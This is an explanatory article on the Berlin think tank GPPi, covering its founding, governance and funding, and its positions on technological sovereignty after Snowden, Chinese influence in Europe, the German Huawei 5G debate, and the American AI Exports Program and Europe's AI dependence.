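# The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) on AI and International Order

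## What is GPPi, and who runs and pays for it?

The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) is an independent, non-profit think tank in Berlin. About 25 people work there on foreign policy and global governance, including humanitarian aid, migration, peace operations, China and technology. GPPi does research, advises governments, international organisations and foundations, and runs dialogue programmes for people from different countries and professions. Its output includes "Authoritarian Advance", a report on Chinese political influence in Europe, and PeaceLab, a platform for debate on crisis prevention. GPPi began working on artificial intelligence fairly late and treats it mostly as a matter of power between states.

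### From a theory of globalisation to an office in Berlin

The institute takes its name from a theory that Wolfgang Reinicke, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, first published as an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. *Global Public Policy* (Reinicke, 1997) separates two sides of a state's sovereignty. The external side covers what a government does at its borders, such as collecting tariffs or altering its exchange rate. Economic interdependence puts pressure on that side, and governments had responded by gradually giving some of it up through lower tariffs and looser capital controls. The internal side is the relationship between the government and the private sector at home. Companies that operate as global networks fuse national markets into a single economic space that spans several political territories, so no government holds a monopoly of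 legitimate power over the whole area in which such a company does business.

Cutting tariffs does nothing about this second problem. Reinicke (1998) developed the argument at book length in *Global Public Policy*, subtitled "Governing without Government?". If markets have outgrown the territory that states govern, and there is no prospect of a world government, then public tasks have to pass to arrangements that cross the same borders as the markets. Reinicke and his colleagues came to call these arrangements global public policy networks. They are loose alliances of governments, international organisations, companies and civil society groups, formed to handle a problem that no state can solve alone.

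Reviewers disagreed about the book *Global Public Policy*. Janning (1998), in a review with the same title, presented it as an attempt to correct a widespread misunderstanding of globalisation. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *A stressful world* sided with national sovereignty, and thought transnational businesses and the "progressives" of the foundation world had a strong interest in weakening the nation state, the one political unit still able to frustrate them. Witte, Reinicke and Benner rejected the premise, arguing that a bigger role for business and civil society does not undermine the public sector's capacity and that networks can add to it. That may be right, but the worry remains, because a network that includes companies alongside officials also gives those companies a say in rules that bind them. Their article thanks the UN Foundation and the Rockefeller, Fritz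 Thyssen and Hoechst foundations for funding, so foundations, one of the groups the reviewer named, did support the work.

In 1999 Reinicke, by then in the World Bank's corporate strategy unit, led the Global Public Policy Project, a one-year study in Washington of what such networks could do about global problems. Thorsten Benner and Jan Martin Witte were on the team. The project's main product was *Critical Choices* (2000), a report for Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General. At the launch event that July, according to Carnegie (2000), Reinicke named technology alongside economic and political liberalisation as a force behind globalisation. He said new technologies had sped up change beyond what traditional bureaucracies could manage, and gave the example of international finance, where outdated institutions and rules had failed to prevent crises. Annan took up suggestions from the project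 in his Millennium Report, according to *Our History*, GPPi's own account.

Reinicke, Benner and Witte opened the Berlin office in October 2003 with almost no money. They had seen the think tank scene in the United States and wanted to bring some of it to Germany. Reinicke was also managing director of Galaxar, a private company in Geneva, from 2000 to 2011, according to GPPi's *Wolfgang Reinicke*. Benner had just finished a master's degree at Harvard and had earlier worked for the German Council on Foreign Relations and the UN Development Programme, according to GPPi's *Thorsten Benner*.

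Paid work on its founding idea got the institute going. In January 2005 the UN Global Compact office, which deals with business, commissioned a review of partnerships between the UN, companies and civil society. Jobs for the German development ministry and UNICEF followed. That year GPPi also won its first multi-year academic grant, to study how UN peace operations learn from experience. In 2009 it won a tender, with the French group Groupe URD, to evaluate a new system for coordinating humanitarian aid. An energy programme that began in 2007 produced two books and eleven workshops. GPPi is small enough that losing two or three people can end its work on a subject, and it closed the programme at the end of 2013 because the people behind it had moved on and it could not find a full-time intellectual lead.

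### Who runs it

GPPi is a registered charitable association, a common legal form for German non-profits that brings tax privileges and regular audits of governance and finances. In June 2025 the association had 13 members, all individuals, and collected no membership fees.

Three directors, Benner, Philipp Rotmann and Julia Steets, run the institute with Wade Hoxtell, the head of operations. The four share hiring, fundraising and financial planning, and most of them also lead a field of research. An unpaid executive committee of seven oversees them and takes decisions with wider financial or strategic consequences. Reinicke chairs it, and GPPi's *Governance* lists the other members as the three directors and three former members of the management team, Witte, Andrea Binder and Claudia Meier. Every member is thus a founder or a current or former manager, which probably helps explain the institute's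 stability over more than twenty years but also means that the committee has no outside members. GPPi also has an advisory board, which supports its work but does not control it.

GPPi names 25 people on a staff list. That is consistent with its entry in the German lobby register, where organisations that seek contact with parliament or the federal government describe themselves. In the entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), GPPi reported the equivalent of 24.0 full-time staff for 2024. This figure is meant to cover only people engaged in representing interests, but GPPi evidently counted almost all its staff, because it reported spending no more than 50,000 euros on that activity that year, which would not pay for 24 lobbyists.

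GPPi also has non-resident fellows, who are academics and professionals with posts elsewhere and join individual projects. Five of the nine experts listed for the programme that covers AI are non-resident. Of the four on the staff, Benner and Hoxtell also run the institute. The other two are Jakob Hensing, the head of political economy, and Florian Klumpp, a research fellow. Before moving into policy research, Hensing spent more than five years in management consulting at McKinsey and its German public-sector branch, according to GPPi's *Jakob Hensing*.

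### From data politics to economic security

GPPi used to call this programme "Data & Technology Politics" and now calls it "Economic Security & Critical Technologies". GPPi has announced no date for the change, but it was probably in 2026. GPPi's website menu still read "Data & Tech" in July 2025, and its governance page still had the old name in full in late December 2025. By mid-November 2026, as GPPi's *Publications by Jakob Hensing* shows, the institute was filing new work under "Economic Security & Tech". The change could have been a little earlier than 2026, since GPPi is slow to update its standing pages and still uses the old name in its general self-description.

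Economic security means protecting an economy against the use of trade, technology or raw materials as political leverage. According to GPPi's *Economic Security & Critical Technologies*, states increasingly use their trading partners' dependence as a weapon, with goods ranging from raw materials to advanced semiconductors. Technological sovereignty is a narrower concept. It is the ability of a state or the EU to obtain, use and shape important technologies without being open to coercion by a supplier. By this definition, a country can buy its chips abroad and still be sovereign, provided the seller cannot use the sale to coerce it. One aim of GPPi's 2026 project, *Toward Technological Sovereignty*, is to sharpen the concept.

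The programme's subjects changed along with its name. Of its four leading projects, two now deal with raw materials, one with technological sovereignty and one with neurotechnology. None is devoted to data protection or online platforms, which were the main subjects of the institute's technology work a few years ago.

### Where the money comes from

GPPi is funded entirely by grants and contracts for particular projects. It has no endowment and no core funding (money it could spend as it chose). According to its *Funding Structure & Sources*, GPPi puts any profit from commercial contracts back into research and public debate, and its teams support one another financially.

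The institute publishes lists of its funders by year and type. In 2022, its funders among governments and public agencies included the German Foreign Office, Germany's interior and family ministries, the German development agency GIZ and Canada's foreign ministry. Three international organisations also funded it: the International Committee of the Red Cross, the UN refugee agency and the World Food Programme. Four foundations contributed, among them Robert Bosch and Mercator, and research money came from the European Commission, the Leibniz Association and the British research funder UKRI. The only private company was a consultancy, FAKT. The lists for earlier years also include foundations close to four German parties: the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats. This range makes it hard to argue that any one party has captured the institute.

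These lists give names but not amounts. GPPi declares the amounts of its larger public grants in the lobby register, in bands of 10,000 euros. The table combines the figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024, from the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024). The last column is calculated from the midpoint of each band.

| Year | Foreign Office | European Commission | Interior Ministry | Other federal ministries | Foreign Office share of these grants |
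|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €700,000–710,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €50,000–60,000 | Economy €150,000–160,000; Family €20,000–30,000 | about 72% |
| 2023 | €620,000–630,000 | €290,000–300,000 | €170,000–180,000 | none declared | about 57% |
| 2024 | €470,000–480,000 | €330,000–340,000 | €150,000–160,000 | none declared | about 49% |

The total stays at roughly a million euros a year, but the mix of funders changes a lot. The Foreign Office paid a third less in 2024 than in 2022, and the European Commission made up most of the difference. The table excludes consulting income, which GPPi ranks as its second main source after public grants. GPPi received no income from gifts in 2023 or 2024.

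GPPi promises an annual financial overview on its website, but in February 2026 the overview still ended at 2022, and no later edition has been found since. The institute did keep up its register entries and attach its 2023 annual accounts to them, so it has not been hiding its finances. The register covers public grants, so anyone who wants to know which foundations or companies have paid GPPi since 2022 has to piece it together from individual project pages. Other institutes disclose more. For example, interface, a think tank that also works on technology policy, lists in *Financial Transparency* the amount it received from each funder in 2024 and the programme the money supported.

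### A programme at work: the Transatlantic Digital Debates

The Transatlantic Digital Debates are an example of what GPPi does with project money. GPPi set up this fellowship with New America, a think tank in Washington, and ran it in 2016, 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022. Each round brought together 18 young professionals from Germany and the United States for two week-long sessions. They worked in government, business, universities, the media and civil society. For the first round, GPPi (2016) chose the 18 from nearly 100 applicants, who met in Germany from 9 to 16 July 2016 and in the United States from 12 to 19 November. According to the call for the 2020 round, which circulated through Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, sessions were planned for June in Berlin and Munich and for November in Washington and Seattle.

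The fellows discussed platform regulation, data protection, disinformation, targeted advertising and antitrust with officials and experts, and GPPi helped some of them write opinion pieces and blog posts. The main aim was to build a lasting network. GPPi's *Transatlantic Digital Debates (TDD)* (2025) lists all 90 alumni and describes articles and podcasts in general terms. It reports no evaluation and no policy change that resulted from connections between fellows. The alumni's careers would not prove much either, because a programme that accepts one applicant in five will have successful alumni whether or not the two weeks helped them.

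The German government's Transatlantic Program paid for the fellowship with money from the European Recovery Program, a fund in the economy ministry's budget that goes back to the Marshall Plan. In 2022, the ministry gave GPPi 150,000 to 160,000 euros for an unnamed "dialogue project", which was very probably the last round of the fellowship. If so, the ministry paid somewhat under 9,000 euros per place.

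Microsoft also contributed. GPPi acknowledges the company's "additional support" on its page for the technology programme, though the fellowship's own page credits only the government. The funder lists include Microsoft for 2017, 2018 and 2020, when the fellowship held rounds, but not for 2019 or 2021, when it held none. The lists don't show which projects each funder supported, so this match only suggests that Microsoft's money went to the fellowship. It is awkward for Microsoft to help pay for a fellowship on antitrust and corporate power, however little the company may have been involved in running it.

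### How independent is it?

GPPi advises ministries that fund it. It also sells advice to companies and industry associations in the same field where it makes public recommendations. Besides Microsoft, IBM appears among its funders for 2017 and 2018. The Foreign Office is funding all of the 2026 project on technological sovereignty, which aims in part to draw lessons for German foreign policy.

GPPi's *Transparency* sets out four principles to guard against undue influence by funders. The institute takes no money intended to influence or control the direction, content or findings of its work. It does not accept funding from anti-democratic actors or those beholden to them. It does not lobby on specific legislation or arrange for donors to meet officials. It discloses all its project funders and publishes an annual overview.

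An outsider can check the last of these, and GPPi has fallen behind on it. The rule on lobbying is consistent with the register, where the institute declares no legislative projects and no lobbying clients. That rule is harder to apply in practice, though, because GPPi brings officials and business together, and a donor could be among the guests without anyone having arranged a meeting. Outsiders have to take GPPi's word that it follows the ban on interference with findings, because audits of a charity cover its accounts and status and would not show that a paragraph had been softened.

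GPPi's publications are better evidence. In June 2025 alone, it published commentaries arguing that German support for Israel must never be unconditional and that the German government was in danger of learning nothing from Afghanistan in its treatment of Afghans at risk. It followed these in 2026 with a study of feminist foreign policy and its influence on the Foreign Office. The government had dropped the policy the year before, and GPPi (2026) describes it as "abruptly disbanded". An institute afraid of its largest public funder would have picked other subjects. However, most of these pieces are commentary, and criticising the government in a newspaper is easier than telling a ministry, in a study it has paid for, that its programme does not work.

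The more serious limit is on which questions GPPi can study. Funders can shape its research by choosing which projects to support, without changing any findings, and because GPPi has no core funding, it can do little sustained research that nobody has agreed to pay for. Having several funders reduces this problem, as do consulting profits, which GPPi can spend on subjects it chooses. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) has the opposite arrangement. A standing federal grant, worth 18.6 million euros in 2024, covers all its core activities, and its rules prohibit commissioned research, but it depends far more heavily on a single funder than GPPi does.

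## What has GPPi argued about the internet, disinformation and China?

In 2014, researchers at GPPi and New America warned Europe that home-grown technology would not by itself make its data safe. Four years later, GPPi's Thorsten Benner wanted Germany to ban Chinese suppliers from its new mobile networks, which in practice meant buying from European ones. The two positions are compatible, but they rest on different ideas of what makes technology safe.

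### After Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the US National Security Agency, where he was a contractor. The documents revealed surveillance of internet traffic on a scale that few people outside the intelligence services had imagined. European politicians and telecoms companies soon proposed many plans to regain "technological sovereignty", and the EU helped pay for a study of whether the plans would work.

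In 2014, "technological sovereignty" did not yet have the meaning that GPPi gives it today. In *Technological Sovereignty*, Maurer, Morgus and colleagues (2014) found the term vague and used it as politicians did, for anything from undersea cables to data protection laws. They collected proposals made in more than a dozen European countries after the first Snowden articles and rated how much political support each had. They then assessed whether the main proposals would protect data from foreign surveillance. Finally, they rated the proposals' wider effects green, yellow or red against each of eight internet policy principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had agreed in 2011. The principles include the free flow of information, privacy and innovation.

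Most of the technical proposals failed to protect against surveillance, regardless of whether they fit the principles. Deutsche Telekom and another German provider, United Internet, had launched "E-Mail Made in Germany", which encrypted messages in transit. Many providers had offered the same encryption for years, intelligence agencies had ways around it, and it did not protect messages stored on a server. Brazil and the EU planned a cable that would bypass the United States, but an agency able to tap the existing cables could tap the new one too.

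"Schengen routing", which would have kept traffic between Europeans inside Europe's passport-free zone, might even have made surveillance easier. US agencies face looser rules when collecting data abroad than at home, so keeping data out of the United States could weaken its legal protection. European agencies would also have easier access to the traffic and could pass it on to their American partners.

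Maurer and colleagues concluded that security depends much more on how data is stored and sent than on where. Wider use of encryption was the exception among the proposals, and would make mass surveillance far more expensive. It would not stop an agency that targeted one person's device, or hide metadata such as who had contacted whom. Maurer and colleagues accepted that it would also make police work harder. They had a political objection to keeping data in Europe as well, because China, Russia and Iran had similar plans for their citizens' data and European rules would give such governments an excuse.

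The technical reasoning is convincing. The traffic lights are less so, because the authors conceded that many effects would depend on how governments carried out the plans. They also tested the proposals mainly against spying and hardly considered that a government may want its own suppliers so that no other state can cut it off. *Blinded by Rage Against US Digital Hegemony*, a later GPPi commentary (2015), also omits the fear of being cut off from its five motives behind the calls for sovereignty. Three of those motives are protecting the secrets of governments, companies and citizens, and the other two are helping domestic industry and increasing the state's control over its people's digital lives.

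The study annoyed people who wanted a European technology industry. Sandro Gaycken, a German IT security expert, called it "propaganda from Silicon Valley" in the business daily *Handelsblatt*. Benner and Maurer (2014) replied in the same newspaper, in *Beware the Siren Song from IT Nationalists*, that the EU had funded the work and that Gaycken had barely addressed its findings. They said he dismissed encryption because it suited the business model of American companies. It probably did suit them, but that has no bearing on whether encryption works. Benner and Maurer also questioned motives, writing that Deutsche Telekom and some security experts wanted subsidies and consulting fees.

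By 2018, GPPi's staff were less sure of the open internet they had defended. *How European Internet Foreign Policy Can Compete in a Fragmented World* (Hohmann and Benner 2018), a study funded by the German Foreign Office, traced the "free and open" approach to the United States of the 1990s, where it meant that governments should mostly stay out of the internet. China and Russia were now promoting the opposite model abroad. Meanwhile, European governments had started to regulate the internet to protect rights and correct market failures. Hohmann and Benner regarded this regulation as a duty, but it exposed Europe to charges of hypocrisy because Europe was still urging other countries to keep government's role minimal.

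They recommended that Europe repair its credibility, find new allies and make countries' legal and technical systems work together. They wanted to keep "free and open" as the goal but redefine it. That is hard because European diplomats then need to explain why their own restrictions are legitimate and China's are not, which the slogan alone doesn't show.

GPPi's technology programme took up disinformation and platforms in German politics mainly as discussion topics for the Transatlantic Digital Debates, so there is little to report on either.

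### Chinese influence in Europe

GPPi's best-known work on China, *Authoritarian Advance*, does cover propaganda. GPPi published the report in February 2018 with MERICS, a China institute in Berlin. Benner wrote it with four MERICS researchers, Jan Gaspers, Mareike Ohlberg, Lucrezia Poggetti and Kristin Shi-Kupfer, and the Mercator foundation paid for part of the research. Benner, Gaspers and colleagues (2018) argued that Europe was worrying about Russian interference while neglecting China's, which would matter more in the long run. Their evidence is mostly cases from the press and earlier research, supplemented by research trips to Athens and Budapest and a MERICS media survey.

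The paper described three channels of influence. The first is political and business elites, whom China courts with investment, promises of investment, and jobs for former politicians. David Cameron, the former British prime minister, had just taken a leading role in a billion-dollar fund for Chinese infrastructure projects. China also punishes governments that offend it. It froze political relations with Norway after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and restored them only in 2016. In 2017, Norway's prime minister declined to comment on calls for Liu's release, an example of what the paper called "preemptive obedience".

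The second channel is the media. At least seven European newspapers, including *Handelsblatt*, carried a paid supplement written by the state-owned *China Daily* and laid out to look like ordinary journalism. The third is universities and civil society. A Chinese state academy had opened a think tank in Budapest, and at Durham University in England the Chinese students' association complained when the debating society invited a critic of Beijing.

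The strongest evidence comes from EU votes on foreign policy statements, which need every member's consent. In July 2016, Hungary and Greece fought to keep a direct reference to Beijing out of a statement on the South China Sea. In March 2017, Hungary refused to sign a letter about the reported torture of Chinese lawyers. That June, Greece blocked an EU statement on China's human rights record at the UN Human Rights Council, the first time the EU had failed to agree on a statement there.

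Elsewhere, the authors acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether China was influencing appointments in European governments or whether governments were acting on their own to please it. They also couldn't trace any effect of the supplements on the newspapers' own reporting, and so far they saw only a limited effect on policy from Chinese work with European think tanks.

GPPi and MERICS saw access to European technology as one of Beijing's main interests, because China needed it to upgrade its industry in fields where it did not yet lead. They therefore wanted the EU and its members to be able to block state-driven takeovers of high-tech companies, infrastructure and media, and the European Commission had already made proposals for this. They also called for a ban on party donations from outside Europe, disclosure rules for anyone taking Chinese money, closer cooperation between intelligence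 services, and protection for Chinese people in Europe whom Beijing puts under pressure. They wanted Germany and France to stop cultivating private channels to Beijing while complaining that smaller countries did the same. They also recommended more funding for independent research on China, which is sensible, though both institutes would be obvious candidates to receive it.

The main objection is that all this treats ordinary diplomacy and business as subversion. The report's map of Chinese influence gives this objection some support. MERICS made the map by searching English-language news from 2015 to 2017 for "influencing events", which included meetings between heads of government, signed agreements and cultural events, so a state visit and a threat each count as one event. Benner and colleagues defended this broad definition by arguing that any contact with an authoritarian state deserves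 scrutiny.

Breslin and Mattlin (2025), in *Bundling Threats*, made a broader version of this criticism about European thinking on China. They argued that analysts call a deal statecraft when a Chinese company makes it, but commerce when almost anyone else does. People who expect China to be a threat interpret each deal in that light, and their interpretations then seem to confirm the expectation. Breslin and Mattlin stressed that Chinese statecraft is real and that some of it is worth worrying about, but argued that lumping everything together makes it hard to tell which parts.

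The report calls Hungary a major beneficiary of Chinese finance and investment, but one of the sources it cites for this is a chapter on Hungary subtitled "Few Results but High Expectations". Expectations can influence a government too, and the report does discuss promises as well as money. It also describes how Prime Minister Viktor Orbán used China as a bargaining chip against Brussels. That would explain Hungary's behaviour at least as well as Chinese pressure does, and it would call for a different response.

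*China's road to influence in Europe can't be a one-way street*, a MERICS reply to Chinese reactions, granted that all countries lobby and that China did not invent buying influence with aid. But it argued that Europe is open while China is closed. Europeans can read the Communist Party's newspapers online, while China blocks many Western ones and tightly restricts foreign civil society groups. This is a good answer to the charge of double standards, but it doesn't help with the problem of evidence. Europe's openness makes influence easier, but it doesn't show that any particular attempt at influence changed a policy. One Chinese news digest for officials nonetheless presented the report as proof of China's growing influence.

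### The case against Huawei

Benner applied the same view of China to Germany's 5G networks, which mobile operators were about to build. Huawei, a Chinese company, already supplied much of the equipment in the older networks. In *Germany Is Soft on Chinese Spying*, a commentary for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Benner (2018) called for a ban on Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE.

He argued that 5G networks would connect cars, factories, and power and water systems as well as people. Whoever supplied the equipment would therefore have access to sensitive data and might be able to disrupt a country's infrastructure in a conflict.

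Benner argued that Germany could not rely on inspections to show that Huawei's equipment was safe. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, had just opened a test laboratory with Huawei in Bonn, and its president, Arne Schönbohm, was confident that the agency could check whether suppliers met its requirements. Benner pointed to Britain, where GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had overseen a similar centre since 2010. In 2018, the British inspectors could give only "limited assurance" that Huawei's products posed no risk to national security. If GCHQ could not clear the products, Benner argued, the less capable BSI had no chance. 5G also depends heavily on software that might be updated every week, so a supplier that wants to do harm could send a harmful update after inspectors have checked an earlier version.

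Benner therefore thought the decisive question was who could give Huawei orders. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party also claims authority over private companies. Even if Huawei was entirely honest, it might later have to obey an order from the state or the party. He thought a ban was worthwhile even though it would raise costs and might slow construction.

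Maurer and colleagues looked at the same British centre in 2014 and thought it an interesting way to combine security with open markets, though hard to copy on a large scale. They also insisted that a product's country of origin does not make it secure. The risk of sabotage explains much of the difference between that view and Benner's. Encryption can protect a message that passes through untrusted equipment, but it cannot keep a network running if the supplier shuts it down. The 2014 study's advice still holds for spying, which was its subject.

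Benner had little direct evidence of wrongdoing. He cited anonymous reports that Chinese agents had once used Huawei employees to get access codes for a foreign network, and six months later SWP (2019) noted that no "smoking gun" had emerged. His argument doesn't depend on such evidence, because it concerns what Beijing could order Huawei to do. The same reasoning applies to American companies, which also answer to a government, and Benner acknowledged that Donald Trump was forcing Europeans to ask whether they could rely on US technology. Europeans could avoid choosing between Chinese and American technology in 5G, because two of the leading suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson, are European, but Benner wrote that they could not do so in many applications of artificial intelligence.

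### The case for keeping Huawei

The operators said that Huawei offered good equipment at a good price and that replacing it would be slow and expensive. This account of their claims comes from Benner, who opposed their position and later collected the claims in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Seven Lessons from the German 5G Debate*. Telefónica told members of parliament in November 2019 that a ban would set Germany back by several years. Claudia Nemat, a board member at Deutsche Telekom, warned of "many billions of additional costs".

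Benner called this disinformation, which seems too strong. He had conceded in 2018 that a ban would cost money and might cause delays, so the dispute was about how large the cost and delay would be. The operators' concern about supply was also reasonable, because only three companies in the world made the radio equipment that 5G needs, and a ban on Huawei would leave two. In *Whom to Trust in a 5G World*, Kleinhans (2019) agreed with Benner that Europe should look beyond technical criteria, but considered a diversity of suppliers essential to a resilient network. Benner replied more convincingly that Huawei owed part of its price advantage to a protected home market, where Chinese suppliers held 75 percent of sales.

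Angela Merkel's government had other reasons for not excluding Huawei. Merkel cited a "no-spying pact" that the government had secured from the company, according to VOA (2020), the US government's broadcaster. If Benner was right about the party's power over companies, the pact was worth very little, because Huawei could not promise to disobey the party. Fear of retaliation was a more serious reason. German carmakers depended on sales in China, and DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, reported that the Chinese ambassador had publicly warned of consequences if Germany excluded Huawei, saying his government would "not stand idly by". Benner thought carmakers that had made themselves dependent on China should bear that risk.

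American pressure did not help Benner's side. Washington threatened to share less intelligence with Germany if it let Huawei in, and many Germans, who remembered Snowden, were cynical about US warnings of spying, according to The Diplomat's *Try as It Might, Germany Isn’t Warming to Huawei* (2020). Benner complained that the pressure turned a choice between Chinese and European suppliers into one between China and Trump.

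### What Germany decided

In October 2018, the German government said it had no legal basis for excluding a supplier and did not plan to create one. A year later, the Chancellery effectively decided not to ban anyone. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Participation in the German 5G Rollout not a Done Deal* reported that suppliers would have to pass a trustworthiness test, but that critics had noticed a clause letting suppliers certify their own trustworthiness. That same month, Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, told parliament that Huawei should be kept out of anything affecting the country's core interests.

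Parliament then forced Merkel to back down. In spring 2021, it passed an IT security law that set up a procedure for deciding which suppliers could provide which parts of the network. The law left those decisions to the next government and did not itself ban Huawei.

Benner had argued publicly for a tougher line since 2018, and journalists quoted him on it, but it is much harder to show that he changed the outcome. Benner himself credited members of parliament: Norbert Röttgen, who led the resistance inside Merkel's party; a group of Social Democrats who wrote a position paper on China; and allies among the Greens and Free Democrats. The Foreign Office also favoured exclusion. Benner did not claim that GPPi had influenced any of them. Australia and the United States had already acted, Germany's own intelligence services were suspicious, and researchers at other institutes were making similar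 arguments. He was probably one of the clearer voices on the winning side, but the law might well have looked the same without him.

The next government did not settle the matter until July 2024, when it reached an agreement with the operators. They agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components by the end of 2026 from the core of their 5G networks, which directs traffic and holds customer data. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese systems that manage critical functions in the access network, which connects phones to the core. In November 2025, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany would allow no Chinese components in 6G networks.

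This is less than Benner had asked for. The three main operators had decided by 2021 not to use Huawei in their core networks, so they have little to do to meet the first deadline, which is a few weeks away. Benner had also warned that the distinction between core and access networks was becoming less clear as more of the system moved into software. The 2024 agreement partly addresses this by covering the management systems, but it lets operators keep Huawei's antennas.

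## What does GPPi say about AI and Europe's dependence on foreign technology?

Germany can phase out Huawei because Nokia and Ericsson make comparable equipment. Europe has no AI supplier in such a strong position, and in 2026 GPPi's staff and fellows wrote several short pieces about the consequences. They accept that Europe cannot end every dependence, but differ over how closely it should tie itself to the United States, whose companies lead in AI.

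### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan subtitled "Winning the Race". An accompanying executive order directed the Commerce Department to set up what is now the American AI Exports Program, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The program backs consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete AI system, from chips to applications. It is meant to keep other countries from turning to America's rivals, in practice China.

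GPPi's article *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (20 August 2026) explains the program and discusses how Europe should respond. The author is probably Maximilian Gahntz, a non-resident fellow, because GPPi filed the article's photograph under that name. Gahntz spent five years building AI policy work at Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, and before that worked at the European Commission on the proposal for the EU's AI Act, according to GPPi's *Maximilian Gahntz*.

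The AI stack is the set of layers needed to deliver AI, and the American scheme counts five of them:

- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines
- AI models
- cybersecurity measures
- applications for different industries and uses

Each consortium must be able to supply all five. At least 51 percent of the value of its hardware should be American-made, and its models should come from companies under American majority ownership and control. Chinese companies cannot take part.

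Consortia also may not use Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, which anyone can download and run. The ban matters to buyers because a supplier can end access to a closed model, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its maker, or the maker's government, wants to withdraw it. A consortium could still offer an American open-weight model, but the Chinese ones are cheap to run, close to the technological frontier and already widely used around the world.

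Companies from other countries may join a consortium, but normally not as the lead supplier of hardware, infrastructure or models. The Commerce Department can make an exception for a "national champion enterprise", but only in that company's home country. GPPi gives the example of the French AI company Mistral, which could provide the models for a package sold in France if American partners supplied the hardware and most of the rest. The same rule would presumably stop Mistral from being the lead supplier of models in a package for Germany. The exception therefore offers little to a company that needs the whole European market to compete with American laboratories.

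Members of the chosen consortia become eligible for financial support, preferential export licences and government help in winning contracts. The department invited proposals from April to June 2026 and received 78 applications. Officials said this exceeded expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico that it was far fewer than expected. The total is a poor measure of the response, because one consortium with a leading chipmaker and a leading laboratory would matter more than dozens without them. When GPPi's article appeared, the department had not announced its selection, which GPPi expected by the autumn.

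### An unfinished scheme or a trade weapon?

GPPi offers two readings of the Trump administration's AI export policy. In one, the administration doesn't know what it wants. Chinese open-weight models were getting better and more popular, and the administration felt pressure to respond, so it announced a scheme before working out what the scheme should do. The Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House science office appear to disagree about how to deal with foreign partners, and the government is both promoting and restricting AI exports.

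The call for proposals supports this reading. It named no priority countries and set no clear criteria for choosing winners beyond the national interest, which GPPi thought left room for cronyism. American companies also may not need the help, since they already seem to sell abroad without much trouble. They might collect government support for deals they would have made anyway, which the government might then claim as its own successes.

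American policy on selling technology to China is also unsettled. In a German commentary, GPPi described the controversy around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as above all a fight over Beijing's access to American high technology, and expected the argument to intensify.

In the other reading, the scheme is an aggressive instrument of trade policy. Washington could let a country buy export-restricted products only if it also bought the rest of the stack from American companies. It could also offer concessions on unrelated matters to governments that chose American AI over Chinese or domestic products. Favourable loans would make the packages more attractive, and any national champion that joined would become more dependent on American supply chains.

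Some of the scheme's American supporters do talk this way. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants exports to make American AI "the global default". *America's AI Exports Program*, from IFP, another American think tank, is more accommodating. It proposes addressing foreign worries about sovereignty with data centres in the buyer's country and with confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it.

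IFP's proposal addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of being cut off from American technology. A data centre in Frankfurt would still depend on American companies for new chips, software updates and better models. GPPi also overlooked the risk of being cut off in its 2014 study of technological sovereignty, where it assessed European proposals mainly as protection against surveillance.

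GPPi concluded that both readings are probably partly right, with the trade-weapon reading closer to the scheme's original purpose and the other closer to its current state. That seems right, although the article gives no case of Washington making a country buy the whole stack to get one part of it. The rules on ownership and hardware would increase buyers' dependence even if nobody in Washington planned to exploit it.

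### What Europe has to decide

GPPi expects much of the American effort to go into large markets where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, so Europe is probably not the main target. But American AI labs need revenue and will push into every market they can, and Washington will press governments not to build on Chinese technology, as it did over 5G with mixed results. GPPi therefore wants European governments to make three choices, and to involve more than their technology ministries.

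One question is which layers of the AI stack Europe should invest in, which it should share with countries in a similar position, and where it should accept dependence. GPPi doesn't pick the layers, but CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, does. It finds that Europe has no major producer of logic chips or high-bandwidth memory, but calls Europe "irreplaceable" in energy systems and connectivity. American companies that want to build huge data centres need turbines, transformers and switchgear from companies such as Siemens, ABB and Schneider Electric.

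This is the best argument for specialising, because a supplier that the Americans need is harder to bully. But "irreplaceable" is too strong, since American and Japanese companies also make turbines and transformers. A European refusal to sell would delay data centres more than it would stop them. The leverage is also slow, because withholding transformers holds up next year's data centre, whereas cutting off a model affects its users the same day.

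European governments must also decide whether to give priority to suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese. Doing so would give Europe more freedom, but it would cost more and, for now, mean using weaker technology. The alternative is to secure access to the best American or Chinese products and accept deeper dependence and a greater risk of coercion. GPPi doesn't choose between these options, but it says Europe must shed some dependencies if it wants to limit American leverage.

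Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* argues that Europe should lead in building a full alternative to the American and Chinese stacks, and that the rest of the world would benefit from more competition and from products in line with democratic norms. It quotes Cristina Caffarra, a leading advocate of European AI sovereignty, who compares AI to roads, water and electricity, which no country would want largely in foreign hands. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, published in the German newspaper *taz*, Hennig (2026) also argues that technical sovereignty should be the goal of Europe's AI strategy and that the risk is too great to waste more time.

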